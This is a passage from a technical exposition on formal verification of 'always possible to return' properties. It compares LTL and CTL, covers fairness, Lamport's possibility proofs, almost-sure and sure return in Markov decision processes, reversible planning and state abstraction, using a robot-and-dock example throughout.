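\pi \models \text{G}\,\varphi &\iff \pi_i \models \varphi \text{ for every } i \ge 0\\
\pi \models \varphi\,\text{U}\,\psi &\iff \pi_i \models \psi \text{ for some } i, \text{ and } \pi_j \models \varphi \text{ for every } j < i.
\end{aligned}
$$

"Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings. A system satisfies a formula when all its runs do. In the lecture slides of Gordon, who gives the same definitions, this rule reads

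$$M \models \varphi \iff \pi \models \varphi \text{ for every run } \pi \text{ of } M \text{ that starts in an initial state.}$$

LTL has one quantifier over runs, "every", and it stands outside the formula. AG EF home needs a "there exists" inside the formula, at each state along each run. This difference alone doesn't prove that LTL cannot express the property, since some LTL formula might still be equivalent to AG EF home.

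### The proof

Let M be a system with two states, s₀ without the label p and s₁ with it. From s₀ the system can stay or move to s₁, and from s₁ it moves back to s₀. Let M′ be the same system with s₁ removed, so that it can only stay in s₀.

Suppose that some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF p.

1. M satisfies AG EF p, because s₁ has the label p and s₀ is one step away from it. So M satisfies φ, which means that every run of M satisfies φ.
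2. M′ has exactly one run, s₀ s₀ s₀ …, and this is also a run of M. So every run of M′ satisfies φ, and M′ satisfies φ.
3. M′ does not satisfy AG EF p, because it has no state with the label p. So φ and AG EF p disagree about M′, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof uses only the fact that a system satisfies φ when all its runs do. Adding operators to LTL would therefore not help, as long as the formulas still describe single runs.

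Without "ledge", the robot can always get back to the dock. If the designer also removes "back", the robot can never return once it has left. Removing an action adds no new runs, so every LTL formula that was true of the robot before is still true. LTL therefore can't express that the robot can always return. It also can't express that the robot can get trapped. The robot with all its actions can get trapped, and removing "ledge" prevents this, but every LTL formula that was true before the removal is still true.

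This matters when developers turn a design into a working system. They often count an implementation as correct if the design allows each of its runs, a relation called refinement. Refinement preserves every LTL property, but *Proving What's Possible* notes that it does not preserve possibility. If a design of the robot passes AG EF home, an implementation that leaves out "back" would be a correct refinement of it and still fail AG EF home. The designer therefore has to check the reset property again on the implementation.

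### "Sometime" and "not never"

The result goes back to *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Lamport, 1980), which distinguished two ways to read formulas in the temporal logic that Pnueli had recently proposed for reasoning about programs. If time is linear, only one future will happen, so whatever is not never true must be true sometime. If time branches, every possible future counts, so "sometime" means "at some point in every future" (AF in CTL) and "not never" means "at some point in at least one future" (EF).

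Lamport proved that "not never P", read in branching time, has no equivalent in linear time. The proof compares two models, one with an extra run, and uses the fact that a linear-time formula true of a model stays true when runs are removed. He also proved that the linear formula FG P ("eventually P is true forever") has no equivalent in his branching logic. So neither logic is more expressive than the other.

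Lamport nevertheless preferred linear time for concurrent programs. Such programs have many possible orders of events, but only one occurs. Proofs about them also tend to rely on fair scheduling, which Lamport could express only in the linear logic.

Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, accepted the theorems but not this conclusion. They objected that Lamport's models allow sets of runs that no real program could have. If two runs of a real program pass through the same state, the program can also follow the first run up to that state and the second one afterwards, but the models in Lamport's first proof lack some of these combined runs. They therefore repeated the proof on ordinary transition graphs, with a two-state example much like M and M′.

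They also pointed out that Lamport had compared only two particular logics. Their own logic, CTL*, allows A or E in front of any LTL formula, so it can express both fairness and AG EF home. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying a finished program, where the aim is to show that all runs are correct. But a specification sometimes has to require that alternatives exist. In their example, a process waits for characters from a keyboard, and it must be possible both for it to wait forever and for it to receive and process a character. The natural linear requirement is that every run does one or the other. A system in which every run receives a character also meets this requirement, even though it cannot wait forever.

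### Systems with the same labelled runs

M and M′ have different sets of runs, so someone who knew the whole set could tell them apart. An observer who sees only labels may not be able to distinguish two models even by knowing the whole set.

Let N be the system M with one more state t, which also lacks the label p. N can move from s₀ to t, and from t it can only stay in t. The labelled runs of M are exactly the sequences that start without p and never have p twice in a row. N has the same labelled runs, because moving to t produces an endless sequence without p, which M can also produce by staying in s₀. Yet M satisfies AG EF p and N does not, because N can move to t and never reach p again. Similarly, a robot waiting in the hall looks the same as one whose motor has burnt out there.

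If full states are visible, the set of runs determines whether the reset property holds. It holds exactly when, for every finite beginning of a run, some run with the same beginning visits home afterwards. If parts of the state are hidden, this test can give the wrong answer. N passes the test but lacks the reset property, because an observer who has seen a long stretch without p cannot tell whether N is in t or still in s₀.

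### What an observer can learn from runs

A run-time monitor observes only a finite part of one run. Without prior knowledge of the system, an observer cannot refute the reset property from this, because M can stay in s₀ for a million steps although p is always one step away. Lamport (2024) makes the general point in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a run in which something never happens does not show that it could not have happened. A run cannot confirm the reset property either, because a robot that has returned to its dock a thousand times may still be able to reach a trap it has not yet entered.

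*Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) attributes the difficulty to the fact that a process may behave differently each time it runs, so a single trace doesn't show everything it can do. Watching several runs helps with some branching-time properties. In an example from *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023), a system that can begin with a "receive" action must not also be able to begin with "close". One run that starts with "receive" and another that starts with "close" are enough to show that a system violates this property.

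The reset property is harder to refute because it fails when paths are missing, and an observer cannot tell from a run that a path is missing. Any finite collection of finite runs is compatible both with a system that could have returned home at every step but never did and with a system that has a trap somewhere else. An observer with a correct model can refute the property after seeing the robot in the pit once, because the model already specifies that the pit has no exit.

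### F home and GF home on the robot

A designer limited to LTL might try F home ("the robot is home at some point") or GF home ("the robot is home infinitely often"). These formulas, when required of all runs from the dock, mean the same as AF home and AG AF home in CTL. The table compares them with the reset property for four versions of the robot.

| Disabled actions | F home | GF home | AG EF home |
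|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | false | false |
| "ledge" | true | false | true |
| "ledge" and "ramp" | true | true | true |
| "ledge" and "back" | true | false | false |

As with AF home and AG AF home, F home is true only because the robot starts at home, and the ramp alone makes GF home false. GF home still implies the reset property, because every finite history continues into some infinite run, and that run must visit home after the history ends. "Whenever the robot is away, it eventually comes home", or G(¬home → F home), is equivalent to GF home.

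GF home is no easier to monitor. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) study a version of LTL for finite observations. A formula is true after an observation if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. F home becomes true as soon as the robot is home. GF home stays undecided forever, because after any finite observation the robot might go home infinitely often or never again.

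### Ruling out unfair runs

The second robot fails GF home only because of runs in which it neglects some option forever. Fairness conditions exclude such runs. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) defines fairness in terms of "tasks", which are sets of transitions that a designer chooses. A run is weakly fair if every task that is available without interruption from some point on occurs infinitely often. It is strongly fair if every task that keeps becoming available, even with interruptions, occurs infinitely often.

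Suppose each arrow in the robot's graph is a separate task. A run in which the robot slips on the ramp forever is not even weakly fair, because the arrow from R to H stays available but never occurs. A run that alternates between H and R forever, with a slip now and then, is weakly fair, because the arrow from H to D is unavailable whenever the robot is on the ramp. It is not strongly fair, because that arrow is available at every visit to H but never occurs.

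If only strongly fair runs count, GF home gives the same answer as AG EF home for all four robots. The robot with all its actions now fails for the right reason, because every fair run eventually includes "ledge" and then a failed jump, and so ends in the pit.

This works for every finite graph. A strongly fair run eventually enters a terminal strongly connected component and visits all of its states infinitely often. All fair runs therefore satisfy GF home exactly when every reachable terminal component contains a home state, which is the condition for a home set. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that on finite systems, no conceivable notion of fairness is stronger than strong fairness of transitions.

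They also warn that careless fairness assumptions can produce false results. A guarantee that rests on fairness holds only if the real system behaves fairly. Probabilities can justify the assumption for chance outcomes such as slips, but nothing forces the robot to choose "back" every so often. A designer who proves GF home under fairness has shown that the robot *can* always return, but not that it *will*.

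### Lamport's method for proving possibility

Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, uses fairness in just this way, as a device in a proof. The aim is to prove "always possibly P" in a linear-time logic. For a system S, given by its initial states and allowed steps, the designer looks for an extra condition C such that

1. every finite behaviour of S can continue into an infinite run of S that satisfies C, and
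2. every run of S that satisfies C satisfies GF P.

By the first condition, every finite behaviour of S has a continuation that satisfies C. By the second, this continuation reaches P, so P was still possible after that finite behaviour. The argument doesn't assume that the real system obeys C, because it needs only one such continuation for each finite behaviour.

Lamport's example has two whole-number variables, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step changes x by 1, up or down. If x is 0, the step may instead change y by 1, up or down. The claim is that the system can always reach a state where y = 17. Reaching such a state is not inevitable, since x could grow forever while y stays at 0. The system has infinitely many states, so a program cannot check the claim by searching them all.

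For the extra condition, Lamport selects some of the allowed steps:

- if x is not 0, move x one step towards 0;
- if x is 0 and y is not 17, move y one step towards 17.

The condition C requires that from some point on the system takes only these steps, and that it keeps taking them for as long as one is available. C excludes no finite behaviour, because "from some point on" places no restriction on what has happened so far. Once the system takes only the selected steps, the number |x| + |17 − y| falls by 1 each time. From x = −3 and y = 20, for example, three steps bring x to 0 and three more bring y to 17. The system can then rest there, so C implies GF (y = 17), and y = 17 is always possible. (Lamport's full specification also requires the system never to stop. After reaching 17 it can continue with any allowed step, so this causes no trouble.)

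Strong fairness of single transitions would not have been enough here. In the run where x goes 1, 2, 3 and so on, the system never visits the same state twice, so no transition is available infinitely often. The run therefore counts as fair even though y never changes.

Without the first condition, a designer could "prove" that the original robot can always get home by choosing GF home as C, which makes the second condition trivially true. The first condition rules out this choice because the history D, H, L, P has no continuation that satisfies GF home. Lamport calls a specification "machine closed" if its fairness conditions exclude no finite behaviour. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* includes a theorem that weak and strong fairness conditions on steps the system is allowed to take never exclude a finite behaviour, even if there are countably many such conditions.

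Lamport also shows that a suitable condition exists whenever P is always possible, provided the designer can prove the necessary facts about individual steps. The selected steps are those that shorten the distance to P by one. For the robot without "ledge", these are "back" at H and a successful climb at R, the same steps identified by the numbering from the CTL check.

This is consistent with the inexpressibility proof, which rules out a single formula that means "always possibly P" for every system. Lamport's condition refers to the steps of one particular system, and the designer has to find a new condition for each system.

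In TLA+, Lamport's specification language, the method needs no new software. When a user asked how to check that a state is reachable, Lamport (2020), in *How Can I Specify a State Can Be Reachable in TLC?*, suggested adding a fairness property and having TLC, the language's model checker, verify that the state is eventually reached. A common alternative is to claim that the state is never reached and have the tool find a counterexample, but Wayne (2024), in *Existential quantifiers over behaviors for temporal properties?*, notes that this doesn't combine with other operators. A counterexample to G ¬home shows only EF home, that the robot can get home from its starting state. For AG EF home, the designer would need a separate counterexample from every reachable state.

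### Requiring the system to stay in a set

If the designer has a model of the system, there is a more direct way round. A program first computes the states that satisfy EF home and gives them a new label, "can return". The reset property is then the LTL formula

$$\text{G}\;\text{can-return}.$$

Lamport gives a version of this in TLA+, where an operator for "reachable by a sequence of one or more steps" replaces the label. The branching part of the property remains in the computation of the label, which uses the whole graph, and only the simple requirement "always" is left for LTL.

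The formula is also easy to monitor, since one state without the label refutes it. For the robot, however, that state is the pit, and an alarm there comes too late. A better set to watch is the set of states that satisfy the full property AG EF home, which is {D, H, R} once the designer rules out "ledge". The requirement for the robot is then

$$\text{G}\,(\text{at}_D \lor \text{at}_H \lor \text{at}_R).$$

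If the robot takes "ledge" anyway, the alarm goes off at L, before the jump. Even that is too late to guarantee a return, so a device meant to prevent the accident has to block "ledge" at H.

Staying in the set guarantees the possibility of return only if the model correctly describes the transitions that lead back. M′ never leaves the states from which M can reach p, but M′ cannot reach p. Similarly, if a fault disables the robot's "back" action, the robot can stay in {D, H, R} forever without triggering the alarm or returning to the dock.

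### A test of the model or of the system

Lamport does not think that possibility is worth proving as a property of a real system. Users want to know that a system will never give a wrong answer and will eventually give a right one, not just that it *might* give a right one. In a note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport considers the requirement that a customer be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. In a sense, even someone without an account can do this, because a meteorite might hit the machine. The actual requirement is that a customer who presses the right buttons must get the money.

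Lamport became interested in possibility properties after learning that Bob Kurshan, "a very reasonable person", regularly checked them with a model checker. Lamport concluded that their use is to test the model. A model of a cash machine includes the customer, and if the customer in the model can never press a button, the model is wrong. Such mistakes can be easy to miss, because a requirement about what happens after a button press is trivially true if nobody can press the button.

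The objection has some force against AG EF home, which counts a lucky jump from the ledge as a way back. It is weaker when the way back depends on the agent's own choices. The robot at H can get to the dock whenever it or its operator decides it should, and that option is worth having even if nobody ever uses it.

Lamport's remedy for the cash machine also works for the robot. If the operator has a recall button, the designer can require

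$$\text{G}\,(\text{recall} \rightarrow \text{F home}),$$

which is an ordinary LTL formula. It demands more than the reset property, because the robot must actually come home when called, and on the ramp this again needs the assumption that it doesn't slip forever. But the formula also holds if nobody can ever press the button. It implies AG EF home only if the operator can press the button in every state the robot can reach, including the pit, so the designer has to check that the model allows this.

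## Deciding whether return must be possible or guaranteed

EF home requires only that some path leads to the dock, whether the robot or something else decides each step. At the hall H, the robot only has to choose "back", but at the ledge L it has to choose "jump" and the jump has to succeed. EF treats both cases alike, as if the robot could also choose whether the jump succeeds. Return is guaranteed only if the robot has a policy that brings it home even though chance, or somebody else, decides the outcomes.

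### Three grades of return

Write $\Pr_s^\pi$ for the probability of an event when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. Return from s is

- **possible** if $\Pr_s^\pi(\text{F home}) > 0$ for some policy π, which is the same as EF home;
- **almost sure** if $\Pr_s^\pi(\text{F home}) = 1$ for some policy π;
- **sure** if, for some policy π, every run from s that can occur under π visits home.

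Sure return implies almost-sure return, which implies possible return. Almost-sure return allows runs that never get home, as long as their total probability is zero. A robot on the ramp R that always tries to climb has exactly one such run, in which it slips every time. The probability of three slips in a row is only 0.008.

| State | Best probability of reaching the dock | Return |
|---|---|---|
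| D | 1 | sure (already home) |
| H | 1 | sure |
| R | 1 | almost sure |
| L | 0.9 | possible |
| P | 0 | impossible |

In a finite model with N states, an agent that can surely return can do so within N − 1 steps, whatever happens. The robot has such a limit at H but not at R, even though its probability of return is the same at both, so the probability alone doesn't show whether the limit exists.

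The exact probabilities don't affect these grades. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that the states with a best probability of 0 or 1 depend only on which transitions exist. This is convenient for a designer who cannot measure how often the robot slips, but it also hides a lot. If the robot slipped 99 times in 100, return from R would still be almost sure, although it would take 100 attempts on average. (Some exploration methods instead require return with probability at least δ, for which the numbers do matter: L passes for δ = 0.9 and fails for δ = 0.95.)

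### Working backwards from home

For each grade, an algorithm can start at home and work backwards. For possible return, this is the backward search from the CTL check, which found {D, H, R, L}. That search adds a state as soon as one outcome of one action leads into the set found so far. For sure return, a single good outcome is not enough, and the agent needs an action whose outcomes are all good. If Post(s, a) is the set of states that action a can lead to from s, the algorithm repeats

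$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup \{\, s : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq A_i \text{ for some } a \,\}, \qquad A_0 = \text{Home}.$$

The final set is called the game attractor of Home because it contains the states from which the agent would win a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes.

In the robot example, the attractor starts with {D} and adds H, because "back" leads only to D. It cannot add R, because "climb" may leave the robot at R, which is not in the set yet. It cannot add L either, because "jump" may lead to the pit. The attractor is therefore {D, H}.

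Almost-sure return lies between sure and possible return, and one pass is not enough to find it. A slip on the ramp does no harm because the robot can try again, whereas a failed jump is final. To tell them apart, the algorithm has to know which states are already lost. It repeats three steps:

1. Search backwards from home, and let B be the set of states that the search doesn't reach. If B is empty, stop.
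2. Extend B by adding any state where every remaining action has some chance of leading into B, until there are no more such states.
3. Delete the states in B, along with every action elsewhere that might lead into B, and start again.

In the first round, the search reaches every state except P, so B = {P}. The algorithm adds L to B because L's only action may lead to P. It does not add H, because "back" and "ramp" both avoid B. It then deletes P and L, along with the action "ledge" at H. In the second round, the search reaches all the remaining states, D, H and R, so these are the states with almost-sure return.

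*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls the extended set in step 2 a random attractor. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025), Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues use the same kind of repeated removal for a harder problem, in which the environment may also choose the transition probabilities within given limits. They prove that if the agent can get the probability as close to 1 as it likes, some policy makes it exactly 1.

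The deleted states lack almost-sure return. The agent cannot get home from any state in the original B, and from a state added in step 2 it cannot avoid some risk of ending up in the original B. In later rounds, a state joins B only if every route home from it uses an action that might lead to a state deleted earlier, or if the agent cannot avoid the risk of reaching such a state. The remaining states have almost-sure return because, from each of them, the agent can choose an action that may bring it a step closer to home and cannot take it out of the set, so bad luck only delays its return.

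This is stricter than being in the same strongly connected component. D, H, R and L form one such component, but a round trip through L depends on chance. Guaranteed travel corresponds to an end component, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever and travel between any two states with probability 1. The robot's largest end components are {D, H, R} and {P}. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* includes a lemma that, under any policy, a run eventually enters an end component and stays there forever with probability 1. The robot therefore ends up either staying among D, H and R for good or lying in the pit.

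### The reset property in a finite Markov chain

Possible return looks like a weak thing to ask for, but AG EF home asks for it at every reachable state, and in a finite model with fixed probabilities this amounts to much more. Once the agent follows a fixed memoryless policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance decides what happens next. For every finite Markov chain that starts in s₀,

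$$s_0 \models \text{AG EF home} \iff \Pr_{s_0}(\text{GF home}) = 1.$$

In words, home is always reachable exactly when the chain visits home infinitely often with probability 1.

To prove this from left to right, let N be the number of reachable states and p the smallest transition probability above zero. From any reachable state, the chain can take one step and then follow a shortest path home, which has at most N − 1 steps. It therefore visits home within the next N steps with probability at least $p^N$. The chance of missing home for k such blocks in a row is at most

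$$(1 - p^N)^k,$$

which tends to 0 as k grows. So after any moment, however late, the chain visits home again with probability 1, and therefore it does so infinitely often.

For the other direction, suppose some reachable state t has no path home. The chain reaches t with positive probability, and after that it never visits home, so the probability of visiting home infinitely often is below 1.

Suppose the robot without "ledge" tosses a fair coin at H to choose between "back" and "ramp". Here N = 3 and p = 0.2, so the proof gives a lower bound of 0.008 on the chance of visiting the dock in any three steps. The true chance is at least 0.48 from each of the three states, so the probability that the robot stays away from the dock for 30 steps is below 0.002.

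Another proof shows where finiteness is needed. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* presents a fairness theorem: if a Markov chain visits a state t infinitely often, then with probability 1 it also visits every state reachable from t infinitely often. This holds even for infinite chains. The slides of a *Model Checking Reading Group* (2021) add that a finite chain must visit some state infinitely often. If home is reachable from every state, it is reachable from that one, so the chain visits home infinitely often with probability 1. The theorem thus guarantees, with probability 1, the strong fairness that a designer working in LTL has to assume.

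The result extends to agents that still have choices. Suppose that a finite MDP satisfies AG EF home with all its actions available, and that the agent always picks an action with some chance of taking it a step closer to home. Every state it reaches still has a path home under this policy, so the resulting Markov chain satisfies AG EF home, and the agent returns with probability 1. Therefore, if return is possible from every reachable state, the agent can make it almost sure from all of them.

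So the lucky jump is less of a problem for the reset property than for EF home alone, because a finite model has the reset property only if home can still be reached after every unlucky outcome.

The check does not establish sure return, because the robot without "ledge" passes it even with the ramp.

### A walk that can always return but may not

In an infinite chain, AG EF home no longer implies that home recurs. One example is a walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with 0 as home. From 0 it steps to 1. From any other number it steps up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3.

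The walk can always get back to 0, because from n it can step down n times in a row, which has probability $(1/3)^n$. So AG EF home holds. Let q be the probability that the walk ever reaches 0 from 1. It either steps down at once or steps up to 2, from where it has to get down to 1 and then from 1 to 0. Each of these descents has probability q, so

$$q = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,q^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 1/2. To see which one is right, let $q_n$ be the probability of reaching 0 from 1 within n steps. Then $q_0 = 0$, and

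$$q_{n+1} \le \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,q_n^2.$$

If $q_n$ is at most 1/2, so is $q_{n+1}$, because 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The probability therefore never exceeds 1/2, and q = 1/2. From 10, the walk reaches 0 with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, less than one in a thousand. Each time the walk leaves 0, it returns with probability 1/2, so the probability that it returns infinitely often is zero.

The proof for finite chains fails here because it requires a lower limit above zero on the chance of getting home, and that chance shrinks towards zero as the walk climbs. Katoen's fairness theorem still holds, but it only concerns states visited infinitely often, and with probability 1 the walk drifts upwards and visits no number infinitely often.

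*Decisive Markov Chains* studies which infinite chains behave like finite ones. A chain is decisive for a set of target states if, with probability 1, it reaches either the set or a state from which the set is unreachable. All finite chains are decisive, and so are infinite chains with a finite attractor, a finite set that the chain reaches with probability 1 from every state. The walk above is not decisive for {0}. But if it steps up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3, the equation becomes q = 2/3 + q²/3, whose solutions are 1 and 2, so q must be 1. This walk returns with probability 1 and the original may not, although both have the same transition graph and satisfy the same CTL formulas, so in infinite chains, unlike finite ones, whether return is certain can depend on the exact transition probabilities.

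A server's queue behaves like this walk if requests arrive twice as fast as the server can handle them. The idle state is always reachable, but the server may never return to it. A designer can make the model finite by limiting the queue to 20 requests and turning away the rest. The equivalence then applies, and the server becomes idle again with probability 1. But the average time between visits to the idle state is 3 · 2²⁰ − 2 steps, or about 3.1 million. I would not put much weight on almost-sure return in a case like this without an estimate of how long it takes.

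### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Planning researchers drew the same distinctions for plans whose actions can have several outcomes. In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues call a plan weak if it has some chance of reaching its goal and strong if it is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It may loop, but it can still finish from every point it reaches, and it finishes only at the goal.

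These plans correspond to CTL formulas. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) develops this connection into a planning algorithm. If we keep only the transitions that can occur under the plan, and the plan stops at the goal, then a weak plan satisfies EF goal, a strong plan satisfies AF goal, and a strong cyclic plan satisfies AG EF goal. So a strong cyclic plan for getting home is a policy under which the reset property holds until the agent arrives.

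The word "strong" has a different meaning in work on undoing actions. Med and colleagues call an action strongly reversible if a strong *cyclic* plan can undo it.

| Return | Kind of plan | Reversal of an action |
|---|---|---|
| possible | weak | weak |
| almost sure | strong cyclic | strong |
| sure | strong | bounded strong |

Med and colleagues vary their example of airing a room to show how a better policy can turn possible return into almost-sure return. Closing the window in a draught may break it, but closing it is safe once the door is shut. Trying to close the door may fail, but does no damage. An agent that keeps trying until the door is shut, and only then closes the window, is certain to succeed eventually. The removal algorithm would find this order by deleting the action that may break the window.

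The term "bounded" in the last row comes from Canonaco and colleagues, who prove that a strong reversal has a finite worst-case cost if and only if its policy contains no loop. For their shopping agent, undoing "add to cart" is sure, but undoing "place order" is only almost sure, because the item can sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart.

They also tested 1,871 actions from 20 planning domains, looking for a single policy that undoes the action from every state where the agent can take it. They found a weak reversal for 900 actions. Of these, 383 also had a bounded strong reversal, which never took more than two steps, and for 506 the search found only strong reversals with loops. One domain, Zeno Travel, accounts for 504 of those 506 actions. In the other 19 domains, all but two of the actions with a strong reversal had a bounded one. The tests left 813 actions unclassified,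 so these counts describe only the easier cases.

Guaranteed return is also harder to check than possible return. The backward algorithms take polynomial time in the size of the graph, but planners describe states by variables, and the graph can be exponentially larger than the description. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete in the length of the description, as it is for deterministic actions. Deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case.

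### Strategy quantifiers

CTL cannot express sure return because its quantifiers, E and A, do not distinguish the agent's choices from everyone else's. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman replace both with a quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is now a set of players. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F home is true at a state if the players in A have strategies that bring the system home whatever the other players do.

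| Formula | Meaning for the robot | True at |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨robot, environment⟩⟩F home | EF home | D, H, R, L |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home | sure return | D, H |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F home | AF home | D |

Their example is a protocol that gives several processors access to shared memory. No processor should ever find itself permanently blocked from a memory cell. Engineers had written this requirement for processor a in CTL as AG (EF read ∧ EF write). But this formula means only that the processors can always get a its turn if they all cooperate, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". The requirement they think the engineers had in mind is

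$$\text{AG}\,(\langle\langle a \rangle\rangle \text{F read} \land \langle\langle a \rangle\rangle \text{F write}),$$

or "adversarial possibility", under which a can get access whatever the others do.

The reset property has a similar adversarial version, AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home. If the designer disables only "ledge", the robot satisfies AG EF home but not this formula, because an opponent could make it slip forever. If the designer also disables "ramp", the robot satisfies both.

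The adversarial version is also more likely to remain true when a component becomes part of a larger system. A robot that can get home only if a door happens to be open cannot return in a building where someone always keeps that door shut. A guarantee that the robot can get home whatever its environment does still holds in any building that the model's environment covers.

No formula expresses almost-sure return directly, because the games contain no probabilities. A fairness condition can replace them. If the environment must eventually let a climb succeed, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home becomes true at R. Fairness generally makes checking harder. Without it, checking takes time linear in the size of the model and of the formula, while the method of Alur and colleagues for strong fairness needs polynomial space and possibly exponential time. The removal algorithm is enough for the fairness that chance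 provides.

### What decides the outcomes

Almost-sure return is the natural requirement when outcomes depend on chance and their probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next. Requiring sure return would rule out the ramp, even though the robot usually climbs it at the first attempt. The designer should also limit the time or cost of returning, because a server that is idle only once in three million steps still returns to idle with probability 1.

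This is a reason to hesitate over the rule Canonaco and colleagues propose for software agents: ask a human before any action without an acceptable worst-case cost of reversal. The robot would need permission for every trip up the ramp, because the worst-case cost of returning is unbounded. The rule is sensible in their models because those contain no probabilities. A designer who knows that the robot slips one time in five can use a less strict rule, because the robot will succeed within five attempts with probability 0.9997.

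An indifferent environment, such as the weather or other people going about their business, is harder to classify. It isn't trying to trap the agent, but nothing ensures that a new attempt has a new chance of success. If the robot slips because the ramp is icy, it will probably slip again. Suppose that the ice gets worse, so that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the next with 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. Every attempt might succeed, yet the chance that they all fail is

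$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The robust models of Asadi and colleagues help when the probabilities vary within known limits. If the chance of a successful climb can change but never falls below 0.1, return from R is still almost sure. If it can fall to zero, return is possible but no longer almost sure. Without any such limit, it is safer to require sure return.

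Sure return is necessary when the agent faces an adversary, such as an attacker who can interfere with its attempts, or when it has a fixed number of attempts and no failure is acceptable.

It is enough to require that return be possible when it depends on another party who can be expected to help. If staff would lift the robot out of the pit, the designer can include them in a coalition with the robot and leave everything else out, as in ⟨⟨robot, staff⟩⟩F home. This is more cautious than EF home, which also relies on favourable chance outcomes, favourable weather and the cooperation of any attacker. Supervisory control usually requires only that return be possible if everything cooperates. Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues point out in *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning* that a nonblocking system may never reach a marked state, because events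 outside the supervisor's control can prevent it.

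## Deciding what the state must record

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on what the state records, as well as on the grade of return the designer requires. Memmi argues that a model cannot be separated from its observer, who selects how much information to extract from the system. Recording too much detail makes harmless actions look irreversible, and recording too little can hide a trap. In the robot example, changing only what the state records can produce either error.

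### A step counter

Suppose the designer adds a step counter to the state, perhaps because the robot keeps a log. Each state is then a pair (s, n), where s is the robot's location and n is the number of steps so far. An action that led from s to s′ now leads from (s, n) to (s′, n + 1).

The count rises at every step, so no state recurs. The robot starts at (D, 0), drives to (H, 1) and comes back to (D, 2), which is a different state, so "back" is irreversible, as is every other action. Even a robot that does nothing in the pit never returns to the state it was in. The model has no home state either, because from any state the robot can only reach states with higher counts. Both results still hold if "ledge" is removed.

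A home set solves the problem. If the designer labels (D, n) "home" for every n, AG EF home gives the same answers as in the five-state model: false with "ledge" and true without it. For a single action, the designer can use an equivalence on states. Write s ~ t if s and t differ only in ways that don't matter. Action a is then reversible in s, up to this equivalence, if

$$p(s, a, s') > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s' \text{ has a path to some } t \text{ with } t \sim s.$$

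*The Home Marking Problem and Some Related Concepts* (Melinte, Oanea and colleagues, 2002) defines a version of this for Petri nets, called a "home sub-marking". The designer chooses some places, and the net must always be able to restore the right number of tokens in each of them, whatever the other places hold.

The designer can also cap the counter at some maximum K. The robot then can't return to (D, 0) after its first step, but without "ledge", (D, K) is a home state. *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories* (2024) similarly puts all clock values above the largest time in the model or the query into one class. If the dock closes at step 20, for example, the robot's state has to distinguish step 5 from step 25, but not step 25 from step 26.

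### A battery

A battery that only drains also prevents any exact state from recurring, but unlike a step count, its charge affects what the robot can do. Widening the target to "at the dock with any charge" does not make the reset property true, and it should not, because the robot could run flat in the hall and be unable to return.

Suppose instead that the dock recharges the battery to 10 units, every step costs one unit, and a robot with no charge cannot move. The robot can now return to "at the dock, fully charged" after a trip to the hall. A trip to the ramp is riskier. The robot reaches H with 9 units and R with 8, and it must keep one unit for "back", so it can afford seven attempts at the climb. The chance that all seven fail is

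$$0.2^7 = 0.0000128,$$

or 1 in 78,125. Without the battery in the state, return from the ramp is almost sure, and the robot without "ledge" has the reset property. With the battery, both claims are false. A designer might accept such a small risk, but cannot do so knowingly if the model leaves it out.

### Merging the pit with the hall

Now suppose the state records only the robot's position on a floor plan, and the pit lies directly under the hall. The model then has a single state X for both H and P. "Go" and a successful climb both lead to X. "Jump" also leads to X with probability 1, since X includes both outcomes of the jump.

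If the modeller gives X the three actions of H, the merged model has no trap. The robot at L then appears certain to return in two steps, "jump" and then "back". In reality, it gets home with probability at most 0.9.

A more careful modeller might allow for the pit by averaging. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines the possible merged models this way, using weights on the original states that add up to 1. If H has weight w and P has weight 1 − w, "back" leads from X to D with probability w and otherwise leaves the robot in X, because a robot in the pit stays there whatever it tries. For every w above 0, the graph has an arrow from X to D, so it still doesn't show that the robot can get trapped.

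Measuring w accurately wouldn't help either. If "back" works nine times out of ten, each failure in the merged model is an independent chance event, like a slip on the ramp, so the robot can get home with probability 1 by trying again. But if "back" has failed once, the robot is in the pit, where "back" will fail every time.

### A test for the state

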